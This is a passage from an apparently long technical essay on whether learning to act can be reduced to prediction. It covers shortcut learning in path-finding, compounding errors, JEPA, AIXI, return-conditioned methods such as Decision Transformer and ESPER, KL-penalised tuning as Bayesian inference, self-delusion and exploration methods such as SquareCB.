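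Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers of two sizes and Mamba, which has a different design, on 200,000 such maps. The models fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new maps of the same shape they found the right path about as often as random guessing would, half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. When the researchers supplied a wrong first node, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, which confirms that they had learned the shortcut.

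Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that this result is compatible with Malach's theorem, because the data did not include the backward search written out before the first node. The result is also compatible with treating path-finding as prediction, since a model with a low log loss on new maps would have to get the first node right. But the experiment shows that ordinary training can fail to produce such a model, even with plenty of examples of a task that a child could do, which is a problem for prediction as a practical substitute.

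Reversing the answers, so that the model writes 8, 5, 4, 7, largely solved the task, even for models trained from scratch. But someone has to know that the reverse order is easier, and most tasks don't come with that information. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried hiding the correct earlier tokens during training, which removes the shortcut because the model has to predict the whole path from the map alone. This worked on some of the easier maps, where the models learned the nodes nearest the goal first, but on most maps they couldn't fit even the training examples. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also describes the method as inconsistent.

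A less drastic approach is *multi-token prediction*, in which the model still reads the correct earlier tokens but predicts several future tokens at once. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, found that this makes a model's internal states more alike when they lead to the same future. That should help with planning, but it can also teach the model connections that don't exist. They trained a tiny linear model on two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E. When the model had to predict two steps ahead, it also strengthened a link from A to D, a step that never occurred in the data, because the training treated C and D as partly interchangeable since both lead to E.

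Their correction trains the model to predict its own later internal states as well as the later tokens, so that each predicted step has to match a step on the real route. This reduced the number of invented shortcuts on artificial graphs and records of taxi rides in Manhattan. Prediction accuracy alone doesn't settle whether models trained this way recover the true street map, because that is a question about their internal mechanisms.

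### Do errors compound?

A mistake in the first node is serious because the model then continues from it. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how such errors can cascade when the model has been trained only on correct prefixes. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has made this a general argument against generating text one token at a time. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that 100 tokens are all correct is 37 per cent (0.99^100). For 1,000 tokens, it is about 0.004 per cent.

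The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that one wrong token ruins the answer. A model can correct a slip in the next sentence, and as Bachmann and Nagarajan note, a separate program can check the output and return to an earlier point. The calculation also treats the error rate as fixed. Training on long sequences tends to lower it, because even a small error rate produces mistakes in many of them. A model that errs on 1 per cent of tokens will disagree somewhere with 63 per cent of correct 100-token chains, so training strongly favours models with lower error rates.

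Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, turned this idea into a theorem about imitation, where a learner predicts an expert's next action and then acts on its own. Older analyses counted errors step by step, and their bound grew with the square of the sequence's length if each error could lead the learner into unfamiliar situations where it kept making errors. Foster and colleagues instead consider the chance that the learner ever departs from the expert. Until it does, both have the same history, so the expert's demonstrations are enough to measure that chance. Log loss suits this approach because the losses at each step add up to the log loss of the whole sequence.

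Suppose a learner has 2^100 possible models to choose from, one of which matches an expert who never acts at random, and each attempt at the task either succeeds or fails. After 10,000 demonstrations, the learner's success rate is at most about 6 percentage points below the expert's, with 99 per cent confidence. This limit is the same whether the demonstrations have 100 steps or 100,000. If the expert's choices involve chance, as a writer's do, the gap shrinks more slowly with more demonstrations, but it still doesn't grow with the length of the demonstrations. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap did not widen as the episodes got longer. The results for generated text were similar but less clear.

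Foster and colleagues' theorem requires the steps to share parameters. If each step has its own, as in Malach's construction, the number of possible models grows with the length, and so does the bound. The theorem also requires one of the possible models to match the expert exactly, which is unlikely for human writing. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) shows that without an exact match, next-token prediction can end up worse than the best available model by a factor that grows with length. No objective of the next-token kind can avoid this entirely, though a learner with unlimited computing power could avoid it by other means. LeCun's worry is therefore justified for models that don't fit their data well, but the simple formula exaggerates it.

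Cao and Vempala measure the quality of long outputs differently. They imagine a tester who reads a genuine passage followed by *k* more tokens and has to tell whether those tokens are real or generated. The tester's advantage is the difference between how often it flags generated stretches and how often it flags real ones. If a model's average log loss is δ natural-log units per token above the lowest possible, no tester's advantage can exceed √(*k*δ/2).

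This limit is only useful when the excess is very small. In the geometry proof example, failing on the tokens that needed geometry raised a model's loss by only 0.005 bits per token. Over 100 tokens, that excess allows an advantage of up to 42 percentage points. Lowering the limit to 10 points would require an excess of about 0.0003 bits per token.

Cao and Vempala's main theorem doesn't require the loss to be close to the lowest possible. It applies to recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and keep a running memory, and to testers of limited size. The argument goes as follows:

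1. Suppose some tester has an advantage of α against the model.
2. We can improve the model by making the stretches that the tester flags less likely. This lowers the log loss by at least α²/4*k* per token.
3. A somewhat larger network could contain both the model and the tester, and make the correction itself.
4. So if the best somewhat larger network has almost the same loss as the model, no such tester exists.

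The loss can't keep falling noticeably forever, so most network sizes in a large enough range pass this test. Nobody has to know what the tester checks, which might be grammar or whether each line of a calculation follows from the one before. The required network size does not depend on the document's length.

This is a good answer to the claim that predicting one token at a time can't produce long-range structure. It is a less helpful guide to real training because it assumes that training finds the best network of a given size. The bound on running time is also enormous. For stretches of ten tokens and an advantage of 10 percentage points, it is about 10^4,000 times the tester's running time, even if we set the unknown constant in the exponent to 1. The factoring example suggests why the theorem needs so much time. A small tester can check factors by multiplying them, but a model that passes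 has to find the right ones, which may require trying an astronomical number of possibilities.

### Predicting representations instead of tokens

*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses a different objection, that a model of the physical world should not predict raw data at all. LeCun spent at least ten years trying to make systems learn from video by predicting what comes next, and was surprised that the same idea worked so well for text. He attributes the difference to the number of possible outcomes. A model can give a probability to every word in a vocabulary, but he considers a useful distribution over all possible video frames mathematically intractable.

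The chain rule is a partial answer, because a model can predict a frame one small piece at a time, as Chinchilla did when it compressed photographs. But most of the log loss may then come from details that don't matter. If each of a frame's million pixels contains one bit of unpredictable noise, the unavoidable loss is a million bits. Whether a car turns left or right adds only one more bit, which is too little to noticeably affect the average.

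LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns the input into an abstract representation, and a second network predicts the representation of what comes next. The encoder can leave out unpredictable details. LeCun compares this with the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature while ignoring the positions of the molecules. He also wants machines to plan by searching for actions that lead to a desired representation, and he criticizes pure language models for producing answers token by token without search.

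That objection is weaker once the model writes out its working. A search that tries an option, rejects it and goes back is a computation, so by Malach's theorem a next-token predictor can learn to carry it out from written records of such searches. Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning steps, so the training no longer relies on prediction alone. LeCun would reply that tokens are the wrong medium for search, and that people search among abstract ideas. He supports this with examples from science rather than measurements, so it remains a plausible conjecture.

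JEPA still learns by predicting, but its score means something different because the system learns the representation it has to predict, whereas log loss compares a prediction with data that the learner can't alter. A JEPA system can get a perfect score by giving every input the same representation, a failure that LeCun calls "collapse". Designers therefore have to require the representation to keep as much information about the input as possible. Zhong and colleagues' method avoids this problem because their model has to predict the actual tokens as well as its own internal states, and it couldn't predict the tokens if all its states were the same.

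## Can learning to act be turned into prediction?

In the tasks discussed so far, the data contained the right answers, as labels, next tokens or an expert's moves. In reinforcement learning, the learner gets only scores for what it tried. Barto and Dietterich hold that reinforcement learning can't in general be converted into supervised learning, although converting supervised learning into reinforcement learning is easy.

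Their phone example shows where a direct conversion breaks down. If *R*(*x*) is the signal at spot *x*, and *x*\* is the best spot, the natural loss for standing at *x* is

*L*(*x*) = *R*(*x*\*) − *R*(*x*)

The caller can measure *R*(*x*) but not *L*(*x*), because *L*(*x*) depends on *x*\*, which the caller is still trying to learn. Whether a spot is the best also depends on the other spots, so you can't recognise it on sight as you would a name in a directory. To find out which of two spots is better, you have to visit both.

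When a task has several steps, the learner's actions also determine which situations it faces. Barto and Dietterich describe a car that learns to steer from records of a good human driver. A good driver never has two wheels off the road, so the records don't show how to get back on, and a single steering error can end in a crash. Foster and colleagues' theorem bounds how often a well-fitted imitator departs from its expert, but it applies only when there is an expert to imitate.

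These arguments rule out a conversion that uses only supervised learning. But a looser one might still work, with a predictor doing the learning and a simple rule turning its predictions into actions.

### Predicting what each action leads to

A *value function* predicts future reward. *V*(*s*) is the total reward to expect from situation *s* onwards, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total to expect after taking action *a* there. Given an accurate *Q*, the learner only has to take the action with the highest value.

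One way to learn values is to wait until the end of each attempt and use the total reward as a label. Temporal-difference methods learn without waiting, using the reward just received plus the current estimate for the next situation as the label. Barto and Dietterich note that this looks like supervised learning, except that the labels come from the learner's own estimates and the situations it learns from depend on its current policy. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned this way, played well enough that human experts who studied its play changed how they played certain positions.

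Values are unusual prediction targets because they depend on what the learner will do later. Suppose commuters at home can take a ferry, worth 0.6 points, or walk to the station, where an express is worth 1 and a slow train is worth 0. In the records, everyone who walked from home took the slow train, and an equal number of people came from an office and all took the express. People who reached the station therefore averaged 0.5 points, so a commuter who compares that average with the ferry's 0.6 takes the ferry. But a commuter who would take the express on arrival should value the station at 1 and walk.

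*Dynamic programming* gets this right by working backwards. It finds the best action at the station, gives the station the value of that action, and only then compares the options at home. In symbols,

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = average of [reward + max over *a*′ of *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

where *s*′ is the next situation. The choice of the best action is now inside the quantity that the learner predicts. No recorded trip from home has the value 1, because nobody has yet walked from home and taken the express.

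The learner can also build a *world model*, which predicts the next situation and reward for each action. Every recorded step is an ordinary training example for the model, and a planning program then searches the model for the best course of action. All of the learning here is prediction, so this is the clearest case for the hypothesis. But the planning may take a lot of computation. With ten actions at each of ten steps, there are ten billion possible plans, even if the model is perfect and nothing happens by chance.

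### The ideal case

Marcus Hutter's AIXI takes this design to its limit, with Solomonoff's mixture as the world model and unlimited computation for planning. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define it compactly. An environment ν is a rule that gives probabilities for what the agent perceives, including its rewards, for any sequence of actions. AIXI mixes all the computable environments, with more weight *w* on those that have shorter programs:

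ξ(perceptions | actions) = Σ *w*(ν) · ν(perceptions | actions)

AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under ξ, assuming it will keep choosing in the same way. Suppose only two environments still fit the data, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. One action earns 10 points in the more likely environment and nothing in the other, while a second action earns 4 in both. AIXI takes the first, because its expected reward is 7 and the second's is 4. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as planning with its current beliefs about the environment and updating them with each observation.

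So the ideal agent is the ideal predictor plus a rule for choosing. But *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* shows that the predictor's guarantees don't carry over to the agent. In one of its two examples, the agent's first move determines whether it gets a reward of 1 or 0 at every later step, and there are two possible environments in which the moves have opposite effects. Any fixed first move therefore leaves the agent with 0 from then on in one of the environments. A predictor would make one mistake and then be right forever, but the agent can't recover because it can't undo its first move.

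The other example is like a lock with a million possible codes. A learner that is shown the right code after its first wrong guess makes no more mistakes, but one that is told only that its guess was wrong may fail 999,999 times. Solomonoff's bound grows with the length of the source's description, about 20 bits here, while the agent's worst case grows with two to the power of that length.

Kim and Lee come closer to turning learning to act into pure prediction. Their agent, AIQI, has no model of the environment. It inserts past returns (the total reward over some number of later steps) into the record of its actions and perceptions. A Bayesian sequence predictor then uses this record to give probabilities for the next return after each possible action. AIQI takes the action with the highest expected return, except that it occasionally acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that, for any chosen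 margin, AIQI can be set up so that its expected future reward eventually stays within that margin of the best possible. Agents that never act at random, including AIXI, cannot have this guarantee for small margins.

The proof requires AIQI's hypotheses to include the true probabilities of its own future returns, a condition that ordinary sequence prediction doesn't need. Those returns depend on AIQI's future actions, which depend on its predictions. A theoretical device called a reflective oracle makes this circular dependence consistent, but no computer can run one.

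*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes a related agent, Self-AIXI, which replaces planning with predictions of its own future behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that, for some environments and some choices of the reference computer, Self-AIXI never converges to AIXI. An agent can accurately predict what it will do without working out what it should do.

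### A reduction without training data

Langford and Zadrozny (2005), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning Performance to Classification Performance*, prove a reduction in the strict sense. They use one classifier for each of a task's *T* steps. The step-1 classifier should pick the action that earns the most reward if an optimal policy takes over from step 2. The step-2 classifier should pick the action that earns the most if an optimal policy takes over from step 3, in the situations that the step-1 classifier leads to, and so on.

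The proof starts with the optimal policy and swaps in the learned classifiers one step at a time. Each swap lowers the expected reward by exactly that classifier's shortfall, so the total loss is the sum of the *T* shortfalls. If the classifiers in turn consist of yes/no predictors, the bound is

lost reward ≤ 4 · Σ √(*e*ₜ · *c*ₜ)

Here *e*ₜ is how far the predictors' error rate at step *t* exceeds the lowest possible rate, and *c*ₜ is the sum, over all the actions, of the average number of points lost by taking that action instead of the best one. Suppose there are ten steps with two actions each, and the wrong action always loses 1 point. The policy loses at most 0.4 points if the excess error is 0.01 per cent at each step, but may lose up to 4 if it is 1 per cent.

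This holds with any amount of noise and any number of situations. Yet Langford and Zadrozny deny that reinforcement learning *is* classification, because the theorem doesn't say how to get training examples. The correct label at each step is the action that is best if an optimal policy follows, so the labels depend on the policy the learner is trying to find. A human expert could supply the labels, but the work grows with the square of the number of steps. With four actions, labeling 100 examples at each of 50 steps would take about a million decisions.

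Other reductions have similar gaps. *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis* lists such theorems and the help each one assumes. Some require knowledge of which situations an optimal policy would visit, and others require a simulator, a way to return to the start, or an optimal policy to consult during training. Malach's theorem about computation similarly required somebody to write out the intermediate steps.

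### Asking for a good result

Records of ordinary behaviour show which actions came before which results, though they don't show which actions were best. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposes using the reward as an input. The network learns to output the action that somebody took, given the situation, the reward that followed and the time it took. To use the trained network, you set the reward input to a high value. Failures are useful data, because an attempt that earned 3 points is a correct example of how to earn 3 points. A single run of 1,000 steps gives about half a million examples, one for each pair of start and end times.

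*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to a GPT-style model. Each run becomes a sequence that lists, for every step, the reward still to come, the situation and the action. The model learns to predict the actions. To use the model, someone enters the desired total reward at the start, and after each step the program subtracts the reward just received.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with routes through a network of points, where each step lowers the return by 1. The model trained only on random walks, but when asked for the highest possible return it produced shortest paths. They also tested the method on nine sets of records from simulated robots that run, hop or walk, scored so that 100 matches an expert. Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, plain imitation 46.4, and CQL, a strong method based on value functions, 63.9. On four Atari games, Decision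 Transformer roughly matched CQL in three and fell far behind in the fourth, Qbert. Some of its success may come from simply selecting good runs, because imitating only the best runs did about as well on most of the robot tasks, provided one knew how many to keep.

*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that when a model predicts actions from a requested total reward, its performance follows the request up to about the best result in the data, then drops sharply.

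### Good results that came from luck

There is a worse problem, which Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrate with gambling. Suppose a safe action always pays 1, and a gamble pays 5 or −15 with equal odds. The records contain both equally often. By Bayes' rule,

P(action | result) = P(action) · P(result | action) / P(result)

For a result of 5, the probability of the gamble is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.25, which is 1. The prediction is accurate, since everyone who won 5 had gambled. But a learner that conditions on a result of 5 and copies the predicted action will gamble every time and lose 5 points per round on average. More data and a larger model would only bring its estimate of the gamble's probability closer to 1.

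Asking for a modest score doesn't always help. Suppose there is a second gamble that pays 1 point half the time but averages −2.5 overall. If the records contain all three actions equally often, two thirds of the people who ended with 1 point took the safe action and one third took this gamble. A policy that copies them averages −0.17 points.

Paster and colleagues prove that a request is reliably achievable exactly when knowing that a run met it reveals nothing extra about the chance events along the way. A request for 5 in the gambling task fails this condition, because a result of 5 reveals that the gambler was lucky. Their fix, ESPER, sorts the runs into groups. It trains the grouping to help predict the learner's actions without helping a second network predict what the environment does next, so that a run's group doesn't depend on luck. It then replaces each run's result with its group's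 average. In the gambling task, each action forms its own group. The averages are 1, −5 and −2.5, so a request for 1 selects the safe action.

They tested this on three tasks in which the best possible average score is 1:

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The number puzzle 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

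ESPER works because it puts outcomes averaged over luck back into the input, and these averages are what a value function predicts. Schmidhuber had already suggested using expected rewards as commands in uncertain environments, and acknowledged that this adopts central parts of the traditional methods, including dynamic programming.

### When asking for a result is enough

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give conditions under which the method succeeds. Some of the records must achieve the requested result, the environment must be nearly free of chance, and the request must shrink by the reward received at each step, as Decision Transformer's does. For a task of *H* steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the policy then falls short of the request by at most

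ε · (1/α + 2) · *H*²

where ε is the chance that a step turns out differently from usual and α is the share of records that achieve the requested result. With ten steps, an ε of 0.1 per cent and an α of 10 per cent, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of 10. If only 1 per cent of the records achieve the result, the bound is 10.2 and guarantees nothing. If there is no chance at all, and the request equals the best achievable total, the policy is optimal.

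This assumes unlimited data, and the amount needed can be enormous. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task of *H* steps in which the number of records needed grows like 10^(*H*/2), or about ten billion for 20 steps. The method needs so many because it learns from whole runs, and a random run almost never gets every step right. Dynamic programming needs only enough examples of the individual steps.

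The commuter example shows a related weakness. No record that starts at home ends with a score of 1, so a request for 1 at home has no match in the data, and a request for 0.6 selects the ferry. Dynamic programming joins the walk from one record to the express from another, which researchers call *stitching*. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that predicting actions from returns can't do this in general, even with infinite data. In their tests, this approach did badly on mazes, where good routes combine parts of different runs, but well on a robot-hand task with only 25 human demonstrations, where the data were good but narrow and one standard dynamic-programming method was unstable.

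Stitching remains a problem for this approach. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the central limitation of Decision Transformers and covers several variants designed to overcome it. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) does the stitching with a learned model of the environment, so this fix also relies on predicting consequences.

Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) make a more defensible version of the claim in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*. They describe many algorithms as alternating between finding high-reward data that are not too far from the current policy's behaviour and training the policy to imitate those data with log loss. The imitation is prediction, but they concede that finding the data is the hard part. Researchers have interpreted even the selection of data as prediction, though collecting new data raises its own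 problems.

### Reward as evidence

Developers often tune a base model, a language model trained only by next-token prediction, with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, and another program scores them. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that if the score is all that counts, the best policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring answer, and the model loses its variety. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. If π₀ is the base model, π is the tuned one and *r*(*x*) is the reward for answer *x*, the tuning maximises

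*J* = average of *r*(*x*) − β · KL(π, π₀)

Both averages are over answers from π. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(*x*)/π₀(*x*)), and β sets the price of moving away. The best π follows in four steps:

1. Define π\*(*x*) = π₀(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*, where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Take logarithms and rearrange to get *r*(*x*) = β log π\*(*x*) − β log π₀(*x*) + β log *Z*.
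3. Substitute this into *J*. The π₀ terms cancel, which leaves *J* = β log *Z* − β · KL(π, π\*).
4. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise. So π\* is the best policy.

Suppose the base model gives a probability of 0.9 to an answer with reward 0 and 0.1 to an answer with reward 1, and β is 0.5. The exponentials are 1 and e², or about 7.39, so the weights are 0.9 and 0.739. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45. The objective *J* is then 0.247, compared with 0.1 for the unchanged model and −0.15 for one that always gives the better answer. If β were 0.1, the better answer would have a probability of 0.9996.

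This is Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and evidence that is 7.39 times as likely if the second answer is right for the purpose as if the first is. One can also get the tuned model's answers without training it, by drawing answers from the base model, always keeping the second one, and keeping the first with a probability of e^−2, about 13.5 per cent. The second answer then makes up 45 per cent of those kept. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for whole runs of an agent and uses the Bayesian view to simulate reinforcement learning for black-box agents.

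Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for tuning language models. They argue that maximising reward without the penalty degrades the text, while other methods that aim at a target distribution work well without being reinforcement learning. Their argument is persuasive for open-ended writing, where variety matters, but less so for a task with one best answer, such as choosing a chess move, where putting all the probability on that answer is not a failure.

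The result supports the hypothesis only by restating tuning as Bayesian inference. The developers choose the reward and β that serve as "evidence", rather than observing them, and Bayes' rule only combines them with the base model. The equivalence also describes the ideal result of tuning, which real training only approximates. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that, in practice, an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early.

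When outcomes involve chance, the *r* in the formula should be each action's average reward. Suppose β is 2 and we start with equal probabilities for a safe action that pays 1 and a gamble that is equally likely to pay 5 or −15. With average rewards, the gamble gets a probability of about 5 per cent. If we instead treat each outcome as evidence, by applying exp(*r*/β) to 5 and −15 separately and averaging the results, the gamble gets 79 per cent. Asking Decision Transformer for a return that depends on luck is the same mistake.

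### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

Conditioning on a result is one case of a more general error, which *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on records of the expert correctly learns that the expert picks each box half the time and that the chosen box always contains the prize.

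When the model makes the choice itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because the chosen box always held the prize in the records. The true probability is a half. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*. The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was because the expert knew its location, but the model's own choice is not.

Let θ be the hidden fact, *a* the action and *o* what happens next. After watching an expert, the right weight for each possible θ is

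P(θ) · P(*a* | θ) · P(*o* | θ, *a*)

After acting itself, the model should leave out the middle factor:

P(θ) · P(*o* | θ, *a*)

This treats the action as an *intervention*, meaning it is set from outside and so is not evidence of its usual causes. AIXI avoids the delusion because its mixture assigns probabilities to perceptions given the actions, but not to the actions themselves.

The error can persist through repeated failure. Ortega and colleagues simulated a machine with five levers, one of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert pulls the best lever 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose a model that imitates this expert pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. If the model treats its own pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies the odds of lever 3 being the best, relative to any other lever, by six. The failure divides those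 odds by three, so the probability that lever 3 is the best rises from 20 to 33 per cent. If the model treats the pull as an intervention, only the failure counts as evidence, and the probability falls to about 8 per cent.

The model that counted its own pulls as evidence settled on a wrong lever in two of its three 20-pull runs, and in one of those it pulled the same wrong lever 19 times. The model that treated its pulls as interventions was mostly pulling the best lever by the end of all three runs.

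Language models have the same problem, because their own words and the user's go into one sequence. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that wrongly says cheeseburgers are on the menu. A customer corrects it, but the false statement stays in its input as if somebody who knew the menu had written it, and the chatbot soon repeats it. Asking a model for a high return causes the same kind of delusion. The user chooses what to request, but the model calculates as if the request were a fact about the world, such as that a coin will land the right way.

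How much this matters depends on what the model can observe. If the boxes had labels, the model would know where the prize was and would learn nothing from its own choice, so both formulas would give the same answer. Many tasks are close to this case. Foster and colleagues' guarantee for imitation also avoids the problem, because their expert acts only on what the learner can see.

When the expert knows more than the model, training can still remove the delusion if the expert is available. After the model acts, the expert reveals what they would have done in the same position, and log loss compares the model's probabilities with the expert's action. The attempt continues from the model's own action, so the model learns what its choices do and don't reveal. The model is still learning to predict, but the expert has to supply the actions it predicts while it acts.

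Ortega and colleagues considered it an open problem to do the same with records alone. If the expert opened box 1 and the model opens box 2, the record doesn't show what happens next. Switching to another record that begins with box 2 doesn't help, because the expert in that record chose box 2 knowing the prize was there.

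## Can prediction replace trial and error?

If no record shows what an action leads to, somebody has to try it to find out. Researchers call this *exploration*, and it usually means giving up some reward now for data that may bring more later.

A learner that always takes the action with the best predicted result may never get the data it needs to correct a wrong prediction. Suppose a website can show each visitor one of two headlines. Visitors click on the first 40 per cent of the time and on the second 50 per cent, but the site doesn't know this. It shows each headline once, and only the first gets a click. Laplace's rule then estimates the click rates at 2/3 and 1/3, so the site keeps showing the first headline. It will show the second again only if its estimate for the first falls below 1/3, which may never happen because the true rate is 40 per cent. If it doesn't happen, another million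 visitors wouldn't help, since all the new data would be about the first headline. The site's predictions would still look good, because it could check them only for the headline it shows.

### One-step decisions

The website needs a rule for when to act against its own predictions. Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, supply one and prove that it works with any good predictor. Their method, SquareCB, is for problems in which each decision has a single step. The learner sees a situation, picks one of *K* actions, and learns the reward (between 0 and 1) of that action only. Each round goes like this:

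1. The predictor estimates the average reward of every action in the present situation.
2. Every action except the best-looking one gets a probability of 1/(*K* + γ · gap), where the gap is how far its predicted reward falls below the best.
3. The best-looking action gets the remaining probability.
4. The learner draws an action, sees the reward, and gives it to the predictor as a new training example.

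If two actions have predicted rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 and γ is 20, the second action gets a probability of 1/(2 + 20 × 0.1) = 0.25. If its predicted reward were 0.1, it would get 1/12.

Under the rule, mistakes that lose reward also add to the predictor's total squared error. Suppose the second action has a predicted reward of 0.5 but actually earns 0.9. The learner loses 0.3 whenever it takes the first action, or 0.225 per round on average. It takes the second action a quarter of the time, and each time the prediction is off by 0.4, which adds an average of 0.04 per round to the total squared error. If that total can't exceed 10, the mistake can last only about 250 rounds. An action with a very low predicted reward gets fewer trials, but if the prediction is wrong enough to matter, the error is also larger, so it takes fewer trials to reach the limit.

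In general, the expected loss in a round is at most about *K*/γ plus γ times the expected squared error. Over *T* rounds this comes to about *KT*/γ + γ*R*, where *R* is the limit on the total squared error, and the best choice of γ balances the two terms. Foster and Rakhlin's exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ, is

lost reward ≤ 4√(*KTR*) + 8√(*KT* ln(2/δ))

With two headlines, *R* at 10 and δ at 1 per cent, the site loses at most 0.044 clicks per visitor compared with the best policy over a million visitors. Over 3,000 visitors, where γ should be about 20, the bound is 0.8 clicks per visitor, which guarantees almost nothing. A simpler scheme that experiments at random, however bad the alternatives look, has a loss that grows like *T*^(2/3) instead of √*T*. Ignoring constants, this is ten times as much after a million rounds.

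SquareCB is a reduction in the strict sense, turning the learning in trial and error into prediction. With the best possible predictor, no method can improve on its rate. The guarantee assumes that one of the functions the predictor could learn gives the true average rewards, and it weakens gradually if that is only roughly true. However, SquareCB still needs trials, with a fixed rule doing the exploring instead of the predictor, and real visitors have to see the worse-looking headline.

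### Problems with many steps

*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to tasks of any length. Each decision is a whole policy, and the learner observes everything that happens while it follows that policy. The paper's *decision-estimation coefficient* measures how hard it is to get high reward and learn about the task at the same time.

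The coefficient is the value of a game between a learner and an opponent. The learner has a current guess about how the world works and chooses a policy, possibly at random. The opponent then chooses how the world really works. The learner's penalty is the reward it loses minus a credit for information, which is larger the more its observations differ from what the guess predicted. If the coefficient is small, the learner can always choose a policy that either earns nearly the maximum reward or gives good evidence that the guess is wrong. Foster and colleagues prove that when a learner can estimate the model from data at all, its average loss can shrink to zero only if the coefficient falls fast enough as information is given more weight. They also give a method whose average loss shrinks to zero when this condition holds.

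The credit counts information that doesn't come from rewards. Suppose one of a thousand doors hides a prize, and a learner can either open a door or read a sign that names the right one but gives no reward. SquareCB ranks options by predicted reward, so it would seldom read the sign, while a learner that plays the game above would read it first.

For some long tasks, the coefficient is enormous even though the prediction problem looks easy. Suppose the value of every action is a weighted sum of *d* known features. Anyone with examples of the true values could easily find the weights for 30 features by ordinary regression. But a learner that has to collect its own data may need an amount that grows like 2^*d*, which is over a billion for 30 features. If nothing happens by chance, the amount grows only in proportion to *d*. When chance does play a role, the whole difficulty is reaching the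 situations that provide informative data, and a better predictor doesn't help with that.

### Exploring by predicting the best action

SquareCB's rule for exploring was designed by hand, but Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) found in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that a model can learn an exploration rule from a prediction task. They generated many artificial problems, each with five actions whose average rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1. They recorded up to 500 trials of each problem, then trained a transformer on these records, using log loss, to predict each problem's best action.

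In a new problem, the record starts empty. The model gives each action a probability of being the best one, and the program draws an action from those probabilities and adds the result to the record. At first the probabilities are spread out, so the choices vary. As results come in, the probabilities concentrate on fewer actions and the choices vary less. Lee and colleagues never trained the model to explore, yet it did about as well as the two classic methods designed for exploration, upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling.

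Thompson sampling also explains this. It draws a possible world from the learner's current beliefs and takes the action that would be best in that world. A perfect forecast of the best action gives each action the same probability as Thompson sampling does. Lee and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent if the model fits its training data exactly and the actions in the training records depend only on what the records show. The second condition excludes records of an expert with private knowledge, as in the example of the two boxes and the frog.

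The model can also outperform the behavior recorded in its data. In a dark room of 10 by 10 squares with a hidden goal, it scored 61.5 points after being given records of random wandering that averaged 1.1. When the rewards in a set of problems shared a hidden structure, it learned to use that structure, even though the method that produced its records did not use it.

All this is prediction, but the training required knowing the best action in every problem. That is easy for artificial problems but impossible for a question nobody has answered. Lee and colleagues could replace the true answers with the actions of agents trained by reinforcement learning, with little loss in performance, but those labels then came from trial and error. The model learned how to explore a familiar kind of problem.

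### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, who invented many of the main methods of reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*, that predicting text is the wrong place to start. He said a language model learns what a person would say in a situation, while a model of the world would predict what happens after an action. He also argued that a language model has no goal. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so the learner can check its beliefs against results. In conversation, Sutton said, "There's no right thing to say," so a language model has no such check.

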